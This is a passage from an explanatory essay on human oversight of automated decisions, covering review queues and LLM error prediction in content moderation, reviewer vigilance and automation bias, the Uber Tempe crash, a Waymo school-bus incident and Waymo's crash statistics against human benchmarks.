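where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and β is a constant that sets how readily the software asks. With two types of post and lifetimes of 200 periods, their formula for β gives 1/20. A type that loses 1 unit per period then gets reviews as long as no more than ten such posts are waiting, while a type that loses 0.2 gets them only as long as no more than two are. In effect, the cost of asking rises and falls with the queue. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how quickly people can review them.

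They also prove that two simpler policies can perform badly. In their example, a post arrives every period and the only reviewer needs two periods on average to decide one, so half the posts must go without review. An ideal system would review the other half immediately and lose u × ℓ / 2 per post on average. Never asking the reviewer loses twice that. Asking about every post produces a queue that never stops growing. If the reviewer takes posts in order of arrival, he or she eventually reaches each one only after people have stopped looking at it, so the reviews prevent nothing. Lykouris and Weng prove that this policy loses at least a third more than the ideal.

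For both policies, the gap to the ideal grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. With the queue-based rule, it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so making posts last a hundred times longer raises the upper bound on the gap only tenfold. In a simulation of 500,000 periods in which staffing repeatedly dropped from nine reviewers to two, the rule stayed close to the ideal. It did much better than five policies that ignored the queue, including one that adjusted to the known arrival rates and staffing levels.

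Lykouris and Weng call full automation "clearly undesirable" in such work because machine learning can err, but their proof shows only that never asking a person does badly under some conditions. The size of the loss depends on u, which is tiny for software that is almost always right. The proof also assumes that reviewers never err. If they err as often as the software does, asking them has no advantage.

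### Predicting a language model's mistakes

A platform that leaves these first decisions to large language models needs to know which of their answers to distrust. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to predict when the language model is wrong. Most of the team works at Zefr, which checks online content for advertisers.

The language model had to answer each moderation question with one of four numbers, standing for no, yes, not enough evidence, or unclear rule, and give its level of confidence. The second model used these responses, along with the probabilities the language model had assigned to the four numbers, to estimate the chance that the decision was right. Posts with an estimate below a certain threshold went to a person.

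If the evidence is incomplete, an experienced reviewer may be able to find the missing context. If the rule is unclear, the reviewer can't apply it either, so somebody needs to rewrite it.

The team tested nine models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama, on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. It also tested seven of the models on 1,680 English texts. The results were best on the texts. For GPT-4o mini, the reported cost fell 71%, from $132 with the best standard method to $38, and the number of posts sent to people fell from 331 to 148. On the videos, the cost for the same model fell from $37 to $22, but three of the nine models showed no saving over a standard method.

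The published dollar figures overstate the method's savings because the cost formula credits each caught mistake twice. It stops counting the mistake as a loss, and it also subtracts what the mistake would have cost. The text test contained 150 mistakes, and letting them all through cost $127, or about 85 cents each. A review cost about 64% of that, or 54 cents. The published figures imply that reviewers caught about 100 of GPT-4o mini's mistakes. If each caught mistake is credited only once, the 148 reviews cost $80 and the remaining 50 or so mistakes cost a little over $40. The total of roughly $120 is far below the standard method's total of more than $200, but only slightly below the $127 for no review.

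Chow's rule explains why. If a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, it is worthwhile only when the model is at least 64% likely to be wrong, and few decisions are that likely to be wrong. If a mistake cost a hundred times as much as a review, a 1% chance of error would justify a review. Bachar and colleagues based their cost of a mistake on the customers the business would lose, which leaves out the losses to people who see a harmful post or have a harmless one removed. The better predictions are an advance, but how much they save depends almost entirely on whose losses are included in the cost of a mistake.

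### Confident mistakes

All these methods need calibrated probabilities. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the predicted event happens, so 80% of posts scored 0.8 break the rules. Suppose software gives 1,000 posts a score of 0.95 when only 70% of them are violations. With the costs in the table and a review cost of 1, the software removes all of them, 300 wrongly, whereas an accurate score would have sent them all to a person. Miscalibration matters only when it moves a post across a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the software treats a post the same way whether its true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

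Language models are often overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested models on evaluation tasks and found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly gave confidence levels of 90–100% but were right much less often. GPT-4o's confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 39 to 47 percentage points, depending on the measure. Asking a model to reason first may not help, since Bachar and colleagues found that it raised confidence and made calibration worse. Both studies used models now well behind the best. Newer ones may be better calibrated, but a platform would have to check this for its own model and rules.

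A model's confidence can be better at predicting whether it will repeat an answer than whether people will agree with it. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 versions of the task and running each three times. Stated confidence predicted fairly accurately whether the same model would give the same answer to another version of the task, with an average gap of 5 to 6 percentage points between confidence and actual agreement. When the models' answers were compared with the majority of human labellers, the gap was 11 points for hate speech and 16 for offensive language. Asking a model the same question three times is therefore a poor substitute for asking a person, although some of the gap arises because people disagree with each other about such tweets.

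The same experiment shows that a fixed confidence threshold is fragile, because the models' answers depend on how they are prompted. When the researchers put six tweets in one prompt instead of one, the models' average confidence about offensive language fell by 6.6 points. Asking for a confidence score raised the share of tweets that the models labelled offensive by 2.3 points. A platform that starts grouping posts to save money would therefore send different posts to its reviewers, even if it kept the same threshold.

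Unfamiliar cases are another difficulty. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 language models on posts that break several rules at once and on rules that change with the setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 out of 1 when every label counted equally but 0.54 when every category counted equally, because it did much worse on rare violations. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under a shopping site's rules, which banned insults, and 0.51 under an esports chat's rules, which allowed most of them. It apparently kept treating rude words as violations after the rules changed.

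Dong and colleagues took many of their correct answers from a panel of three language models, with people settling the cases on which all three disagreed. Their results show that models make more mistakes on unusual cases, but because they did not measure confidence, the results do not show that the models would fail to flag those cases as uncertain. Bachar and colleagues come closer to showing such a failure. They describe models assigning high probabilities to wrong answers when a rule was ambiguous or evidence was missing, the situations where a reviewer would be most useful.

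Remote assistance for driverless cars has the same weakness. If a car's software classifies a flooded road as merely wet, nothing triggers a request for human help.

### Posts that never reach a reviewer

Reviewers' decisions also train the software, so it may never correct its mistakes about posts they don't see. Lykouris and Weng construct an example with two types of post. Text posts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful, but the software starts without these figures. Videos have shorter lifetimes and arrive only after many texts are already waiting for review. The software sends reviewers to the longest queue, which is always the text queue. Nobody reviews a video, so the software never learns that most are harmful and leaves them all up.

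In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the version of the rule that failed sent reviewers no videos. It deliberately overestimated the value of reviewing unfamiliar posts, a standard technique for making software explore. But it counted only the benefit to the post being reviewed and left out what the software would learn about later posts.

Their remedy is a second queue that holds one post. If that queue is empty and the software can't determine with confidence whether a type of post is harmful on average, the next post of that type goes there, and reviewers take it first. This uses little of the reviewers' time, because the number of such posts grows only with the logarithm of the running time. In the simulation, the software soon learned that videos were harmful.

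The second queue works when the software can detect that it has little data about a type. It doesn't help when a new kind of harmful post has the same measurable features as thousands of harmless ones, for example because users have invented a code word that looks like ordinary slang. The software then has plenty of data and a confident estimate, so it doesn't send the post to a person.

### Random audits

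A random audit can find the software's confident mistakes because it samples from all decisions, regardless of confidence. In the simulation with videos and texts, 40% of the later posts were videos, so a random sample of just ten of them would have had a more than 99% chance of including a video.

Chow's paper points out that the error rate can be calculated directly from how often the machine rejects cases at different thresholds, without checking any answers. But this works only if the probabilities are right, and an audit is how a platform finds out whether they are. The number of decisions it needs to check is approximately

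n = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / d²

where q is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin either way, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To measure an error rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, q is 0.01 and d is 0.002, which gives about 9,500 decisions. At 30 seconds each, that is 79 hours of work, or two weeks for one person. The total number of posts hardly affects the result, so the same sample is enough for a million decisions or 60 billion.

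That figure covers only one overall error rate, which can hide differences between types of error and between languages. Take the hypothetical system from earlier that checks 100,000 posts, wrongly removes 990 and misses 100. A random sample of 9,500 would contain about 94 wrong removals but only nine or ten misses, too few to measure the miss rate accurately. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 points, auditors need to check about 96,000 posts, which takes 800 hours. A platform that wants separate figures for each language needs a separate sample for each. The platform can save some work by sampling high-scoring posts more heavily and correcting the estimate for this, as long as every post has some chance of selection.

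Lykouris and Weng object to reserving reviewers for separate labelling work, because a fixed reserve can't adapt to changes in the flow of posts and may waste reviewers' time. Their second queue is probably more efficient for filling gaps that the software can identify. But only a random sample can reveal the gaps that the software can't identify, and 79 hours is little time for a platform with thousands of reviewers.

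Audits are less useful in driving because serious mistakes are so rare per mile that a sample of ordinary trips would contain hardly any. Estimating crash rates therefore requires counting crashes over very long distances. An operator could still sample moments when a car continued without requesting help, and have people judge whether it should have requested it.

An audit's result also depends on how accurate the auditors are. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as mistakes, a true error rate of 1% looks like about 2%, and a larger sample narrows the margin of error without correcting the figure. Reiter and colleagues compared five versions of a task in which people labelled the same 3,000 tweets. The share of tweets labelled offensive varied between versions with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, many times the 0.2-point margin in the example. Language models would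 be even less reliable auditors. The usual formula gives a margin of 1.5 points either way for their labels, but the margin grows to 12.8 points when it includes variation from the choice of model and task design.

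## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

An audit can show how often a company's software is wrong, but not whether a reviewer would have corrected its mistakes. Review is *nominal* if the procedure merely includes a person, and *effective* if that person improves the decisions. An effective reviewer needs the time, information and competence to judge the case, and the authority to overrule the machine. Disagreeing also has to be a realistic option. Moderators have a good reason to agree with the machine if they can do so with one click but must justify every disagreement in writing.

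Even a reviewer who has all of this can do harm. Suppose the machine gets a share e of its decisions wrong. The reviewer corrects a share s of those mistakes, but also overturns a share t of the decisions that were right. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × s > (1 − e) × t

Here is what happens to 10,000 decisions if the reviewer corrects 60% of the mistakes and overturns 2% of the correct decisions:

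| Machine's mistakes | Reviewer corrects | Reviewer adds | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 580 |
| 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but does more harm than good once the machine's error rate falls below about 3.2%. This assumes all mistakes are equally bad, which they rarely are. In real work, s and t also depend on the conditions, and checking a machine that is usually right tends to make people miss things.

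### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem for the air force in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people made mistakes.

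*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews research since 1948, when Mackworth reported a clear drop in watchers' performance after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the drop, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes also helped a great deal. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become worse at telling signals from background, become more reluctant to report doubtful signals, or stop looking for a while.

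This research applies most directly to a human on the loop, such as a safety driver in a test car. A moderator has to answer one case after another and can't drift off unnoticed for minutes at a time. But moderators may have a related problem, since people often overlook things they rarely come across.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate quadrupled, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that across many such tasks, the miss rate usually rises from 10% to 30–40%. When targets are rare, people mainly want more evidence before they report one, and their ability to recognise one changes less. They also give up searching sooner. False alarms usually fall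 as misses rise, so both s and t in the formula above go down.

Experience does little to stop people from missing rare items, since radiologists and airport security officers miss them as novices do. People miss extremely rare items even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

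A person who confirms a machine's decisions has to spot its rare mistakes. If software is right about 99% of the posts it flags for removal, a reviewer who must approve each removal is looking for an error that turns up once in a hundred cases. As the software improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to notice. Escalation saves reviewers time by sending them the doubtful cases. It also avoids much of the problem of staying attentive, because either answer is fairly common in those cases.

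Unlike luggage screeners, content moderators classify what is in front of them and don't usually have to search for it in a cluttered picture. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people received no feedback and one category became rare. People widened the category to include milder examples rather than missing it. Feedback after each answer reversed the effect, because it kept confirming how rare the category was. A moderator who seldom sees real hate speech and never learns which decisions were right might therefore become too strict. That would raise t, which platforms would need to measure separately from missed violations.

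### Trusting the machine's answer

Reviewers often see the machine's answer along with the case, and automation bias is the tendency to accept that answer without checking it enough. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects evidence of this bias from public services. For example, police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate, although they were supposed to be checking the matches. Training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, and it persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

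In some experiments, people trusted a machine's recommendation more when it came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong. A score can also influence people who don't simply follow it. When judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and sentencing, those who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other factors.

People also overrule machines in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. A high rate of disagreement is therefore no better proof of effective review than a high rate of agreement. However, Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's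 errors.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than people, then ask those same people to check the machine. Green applies this to algorithms that make predictions. Judging a prediction is harder than making one, so the overseer's new job is harder than the old one. People who rarely do the task themselves also lose some of the skill they need when the machine fails.

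The argument against human review is strongest when the reviewer has the same information as the machine and is less able to use it. But a moderator who knows the local slang, or a remote agent who can see that a police officer is waving traffic through, may be worse than the software on average and still better on the cases it gets wrong. Experiments can test whether people manage to use such advantages.

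### What happens when people and machines combine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

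| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI's help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine, whereas people who are bad at it overrule the machine at the wrong moments.

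The same team has since automated its method in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier pattern by chance.

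Neither analysis shows that human review is useless. In more than 95% of the systems in the first analysis, a person received the machine's input and then made the final decision, which is only one way to arrange a review. Just three of the 106 experiments assigned people and machines separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive but too uncertain to mean much. The 2026 update also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but it could not establish that the division was the cause. Both findings favour escalating some cases to a person over asking a person to approve everything. They also suggest that requiring approval becomes harder to justify as models outperform reviewers, at least for tasks where both kinds of error are about equally harmful.

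### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed account of the last six seconds:

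| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The software detects something about 107 metres ahead. |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would probably now see the pedestrian. |
| About 2 | The last chance to stop in time by braking fully. |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent but holds back the brakes for one second. |
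| About 1 | The driver looks up. |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer left. |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. The software had classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it changed the label, it did not use her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

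Uber had programmed the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms and to give the driver time to take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, and by then it couldn't. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and relied on the driver as the backup in its place. In Volvo's simulations, Volvo's system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

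Uber's backup driver was watching a television show on her phone. Records show that it streamed throughout the trip, and the camera inside the car shows her looking down for nearly a third of it. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds continuously. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and nobody at Uber appears to have reviewed a recording of her at work.

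About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Uber said managers spot-checked the videos, but they usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 drivers using phones, out of a workforce of 254 at the time of the crash.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects to treating her as the probable cause because he thinks so many uneventful trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable.

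The Uber driver chose to stream a show and had been on duty for only about 45 minutes, so her inattention was not inevitable. Mackworth's watchers, by contrast, lapsed while trying to pay attention. But the cases of the 18 other drivers suggest that the job itself encouraged such behaviour. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when an automated system rarely fails, and concludes that humans are very poor at this kind of monitoring. Uber relied on its drivers to pay attention but did little to ensure that they did. An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to react, so supervision could have prevented the crash.

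### Supervision in ordinary cars

Drivers of Level 2 cars do much the same job, without the training. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising can wear down their attention and that many trust the technology too much. NTSB found inattention and overreliance among the probable causes of two earlier crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018.

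Individual crashes can't show whether a supervised system is safer than ordinary driving. In 2024 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which American insurers fund, reported that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars had not clearly reduced insurance claims beyond the reduction from ordinary features such as automatic emergency braking. This finding is evidence against a large benefit from software and supervisor together. It doesn't isolate the supervisor's contribution, which is probably substantial because a Level 2 car would be far more dangerous without an attentive driver.

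A direct test would run the same software with and without a supervisor on similar roads. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report to the police, 64 happened without anyone at the wheel and 25 under supervision. These counts can't be fairly compared without the distance driven in each mode, which companies don't have to report. Supervised test cars may also run newer software in harder places, which would make supervisors look less useful than they are.

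### The school bus in Austin

A Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 after a remote agent's mistaken "No" undid the car's correct decision. In the Tempe case, by contrast, the driver did nothing when the machine needed correcting.

According to the NTSB, the weather was clear and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was on the other side of an undivided road. Four other cars had passed the bus by the time the agent replied, and the car behind the Waymo then followed it.

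The agent's answer was wrong, but NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the start of the investigation. The preliminary account leaves out what the agent could see on the screen, how long the agent looked and how often agents get this question.

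Each of those details would suggest a different reason for the failure. If the lights or stop arms were hard to see on the video, the agent lacked information. If other requests were waiting, the agent may have lacked time. If nearly every such prompt is about an ordinary bus or a parked van, the rare-target effect could have played a part. A long, dull watch is a less likely explanation, since the prompt had just drawn the agent's attention to the scene.

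The question may also have been poorly worded, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" could mean that either condition was absent. Separate questions would have shown which one the agent got wrong. The software might then have detected a conflict with its own assessment and kept the automated vehicle where it was.

Waymo also had no reason to rely on a single answer in this situation. A month earlier, it had recalled the software because cars could drive past school buses after first slowing or stopping. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reported in November that regulators were investigating whether the repair was adequate. Asking a human is a poor safeguard against a known weakness if one wrong answer can override a safe default.

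### Can oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's article on public-sector algorithms, which surveys 41 policy documents, argues that reviewers are unreliable and that requiring human oversight can also legitimise systems governments shouldn't use at all. For example, when critics call an algorithm inaccurate or unfair, an agency can promise that a person will make the final decision. This seems to answer the criticism, so the agency adopts the algorithm. If the person fails to correct its mistakes, the promise has made matters worse, because without it the agency might have had to improve the algorithm or give it up.

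Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court worried about the program's errors and biases, so it insisted that judges keep their discretion. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to justify changing them.

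Part of Green's argument would hold even if reviewers caught every mistake. Green thinks perfect review would not address the objection that police facial recognition expands surveillance, and might even make the technology harder to oppose. Green also thinks oversight rules shift blame from the agency to the nearest employee.

Green opposes governments dropping human oversight and letting algorithms run alone. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Algorithms could make most decisions where they are trustworthy and the decision calls for little discretion. People should decide alone where discretion matters a great deal and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

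Green's argument holds for platforms and cars where regulators would refuse to permit a system without the promise of human review, because a nominal reviewer then lets a flawed system through. This describes Uber's test car fairly well, since it was on public roads only because a person was supposed to catch its mistakes. Large platforms, by contrast, would use software with or without reviewers because nobody can read every post. Weak review there may still do some good, and the harm comes mainly from advertising it as a safeguard. Green's demand for evidence seems reasonable in both cases, since a company that relies on reviewers to make a system acceptable ought to know what share of mistakes they catch.

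### Designing a review that works

One way to test whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes is to plant cases with known answers in their queue. Airports in many countries do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Officers learn immediately when they have found a planted weapon, and in the United States those who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain.

Planted cases may also improve performance. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. For half the students, one block also included 50 planted displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, which raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. These students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and their false alarms stayed rare.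 Further experiments suggested that the planted cases worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone could not explain the benefit.

Becker and colleagues also found that when students looked for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter helped them find that letter much more than the other. Platforms can therefore plant examples of known mistakes to help reviewers catch them, but should expect less help with new kinds of mistakes. Searching for letters is also very different from judging sarcasm. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

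If 1% of the decisions in a queue are mistakes, planting ten wrong decisions for every hundred real ones raises the share of mistakes to 10% and adds only a tenth to the workload. The planted mistakes also give an estimate of s: if a reviewer catches 60 out of 100, s is probably between 50% and 70%. Planting correct decisions as well would give an estimate of t.

Other plausible remedies have done less well. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to remove the rare-target effect, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those bursts also raised false alarms. There is some support for a simple measure, letting people correct their last answer.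 Part of the effect can come from the habit of pressing the same button repeatedly, and people who can go back sometimes catch the slip.

Because of automation bias, reviewers should answer before seeing what the machine decided. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. The gain can be large because a reviewer who is worse than the machine can still help if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the software misjudges 5% of posts and each reviewer misjudges 10%, independently of each other. A reviewer judges each post without seeing the software's answer, and a second reviewer settles any disagreement. The software and the first reviewer disagree on 14% of posts and are both wrong on 0.5%. The second reviewer misjudges 10% of the disagreements, so 1.9% of all posts get the wrong outcome, compared with 5% if the software worked alone or the first reviewer simply copied it.

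Real reviewers wouldn't do quite so well, because people and software tend to struggle with the same ambiguous posts. To hide the software's decision from reviewers, the platform also has to mix in posts that the software would keep. Otherwise, reviewers would know that the software had marked every post in the queue for removal. At 1.14 reviews per post, the method is practical only for the small share of posts that a platform sends to people.

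Limits on workload have the longest record, going back to Mackworth's breaks. After the crash in Tempe, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB considered these changes a start. The performance of Mackworth's watchers clearly dropped after half an hour, so with a four-hour limit a great deal still depends on the cameras and the second person. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, which works even when nobody is paying attention.

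A safety driver can't give an independent answer before the car acts, and no company can plant a pedestrian on a public road to test the driver. Remote agents are easier to test because they work from recorded and live images. A company could mix old clips of school buses into an agent's ordinary requests, without sending the answers to any car, and count how often the agent says "No".

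## Error rates of driverless cars and human drivers

Many supporters of driverless cars think driving software no longer needs a person at the wheel. Their argument from lower error has three steps:

1. Driverless cars crash less often than people do under the same conditions.
2. Fewer crashes are better.
3. Therefore the human driver should go.

Most of the evidence for step 1 concerns Waymo. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage, but until recently its competitors did not.

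### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Per million miles, they were involved in 0.67 crashes that injured somebody, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo (2026) announced these results, its latest, on 24 September. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the company publishes about three months after each quarter ends. The next figures should therefore appear around the end of December.

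| Area | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human benchmark | Serious crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
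| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The serious-injury rates are based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere, compared with about 58 across all locations for average drivers. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap. If Waymo's true rate would produce nine such crashes on average over this distance, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing three or fewer, and nine would still be 84% below the benchmark. The count may rise a little, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

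Waymo's injury crash rate varies little between cities, but the human rate varies more than threefold, so the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark used. Waymo's rate is 90% below the local human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. If the Los Angeles benchmark were used for both cities, Waymo's San Francisco rate would be 73% below it.

The advantage also differs by type of crash. These are the main types of injury crash, with the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance:

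| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's cars have almost eliminated injury crashes at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and its table doesn't separate crashes where its car hit the vehicle ahead from those where another vehicle hit its car from behind. Good software can prevent most crashes into the vehicle ahead but has much less control over whether another driver hits the car from behind.

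### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

A raw count of reported crashes would make Waymo look far worse than it is, because Waymo reports minor collisions that few people would call the police about. In 41% of the crashes it reports to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. Waymo therefore compares only crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, which both its reports and police records capture better.

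The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

Crash rates differ depending on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make an average fleet look about 75% more dangerous than other drivers.

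Waymo also weights the benchmark by location. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same split would have a rate of 5.2. Comparing the fleet with the 2.8 figure would make it look worse because it drives more where crashes are common. The weighting uses annual mileage, so it can't adjust for time of day, and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

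The third choice is how to treat unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. This adjustment is the most open to doubt, because it applies a national estimate to cities that may differ. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its advantage there look slightly smaller than it is.

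### The IIHS study

IIHS used its own method to test Waymo's record. Its researchers took the crash reports that driverless car companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without an actual crash. They kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, including any in which an airbag deployed but excluding those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

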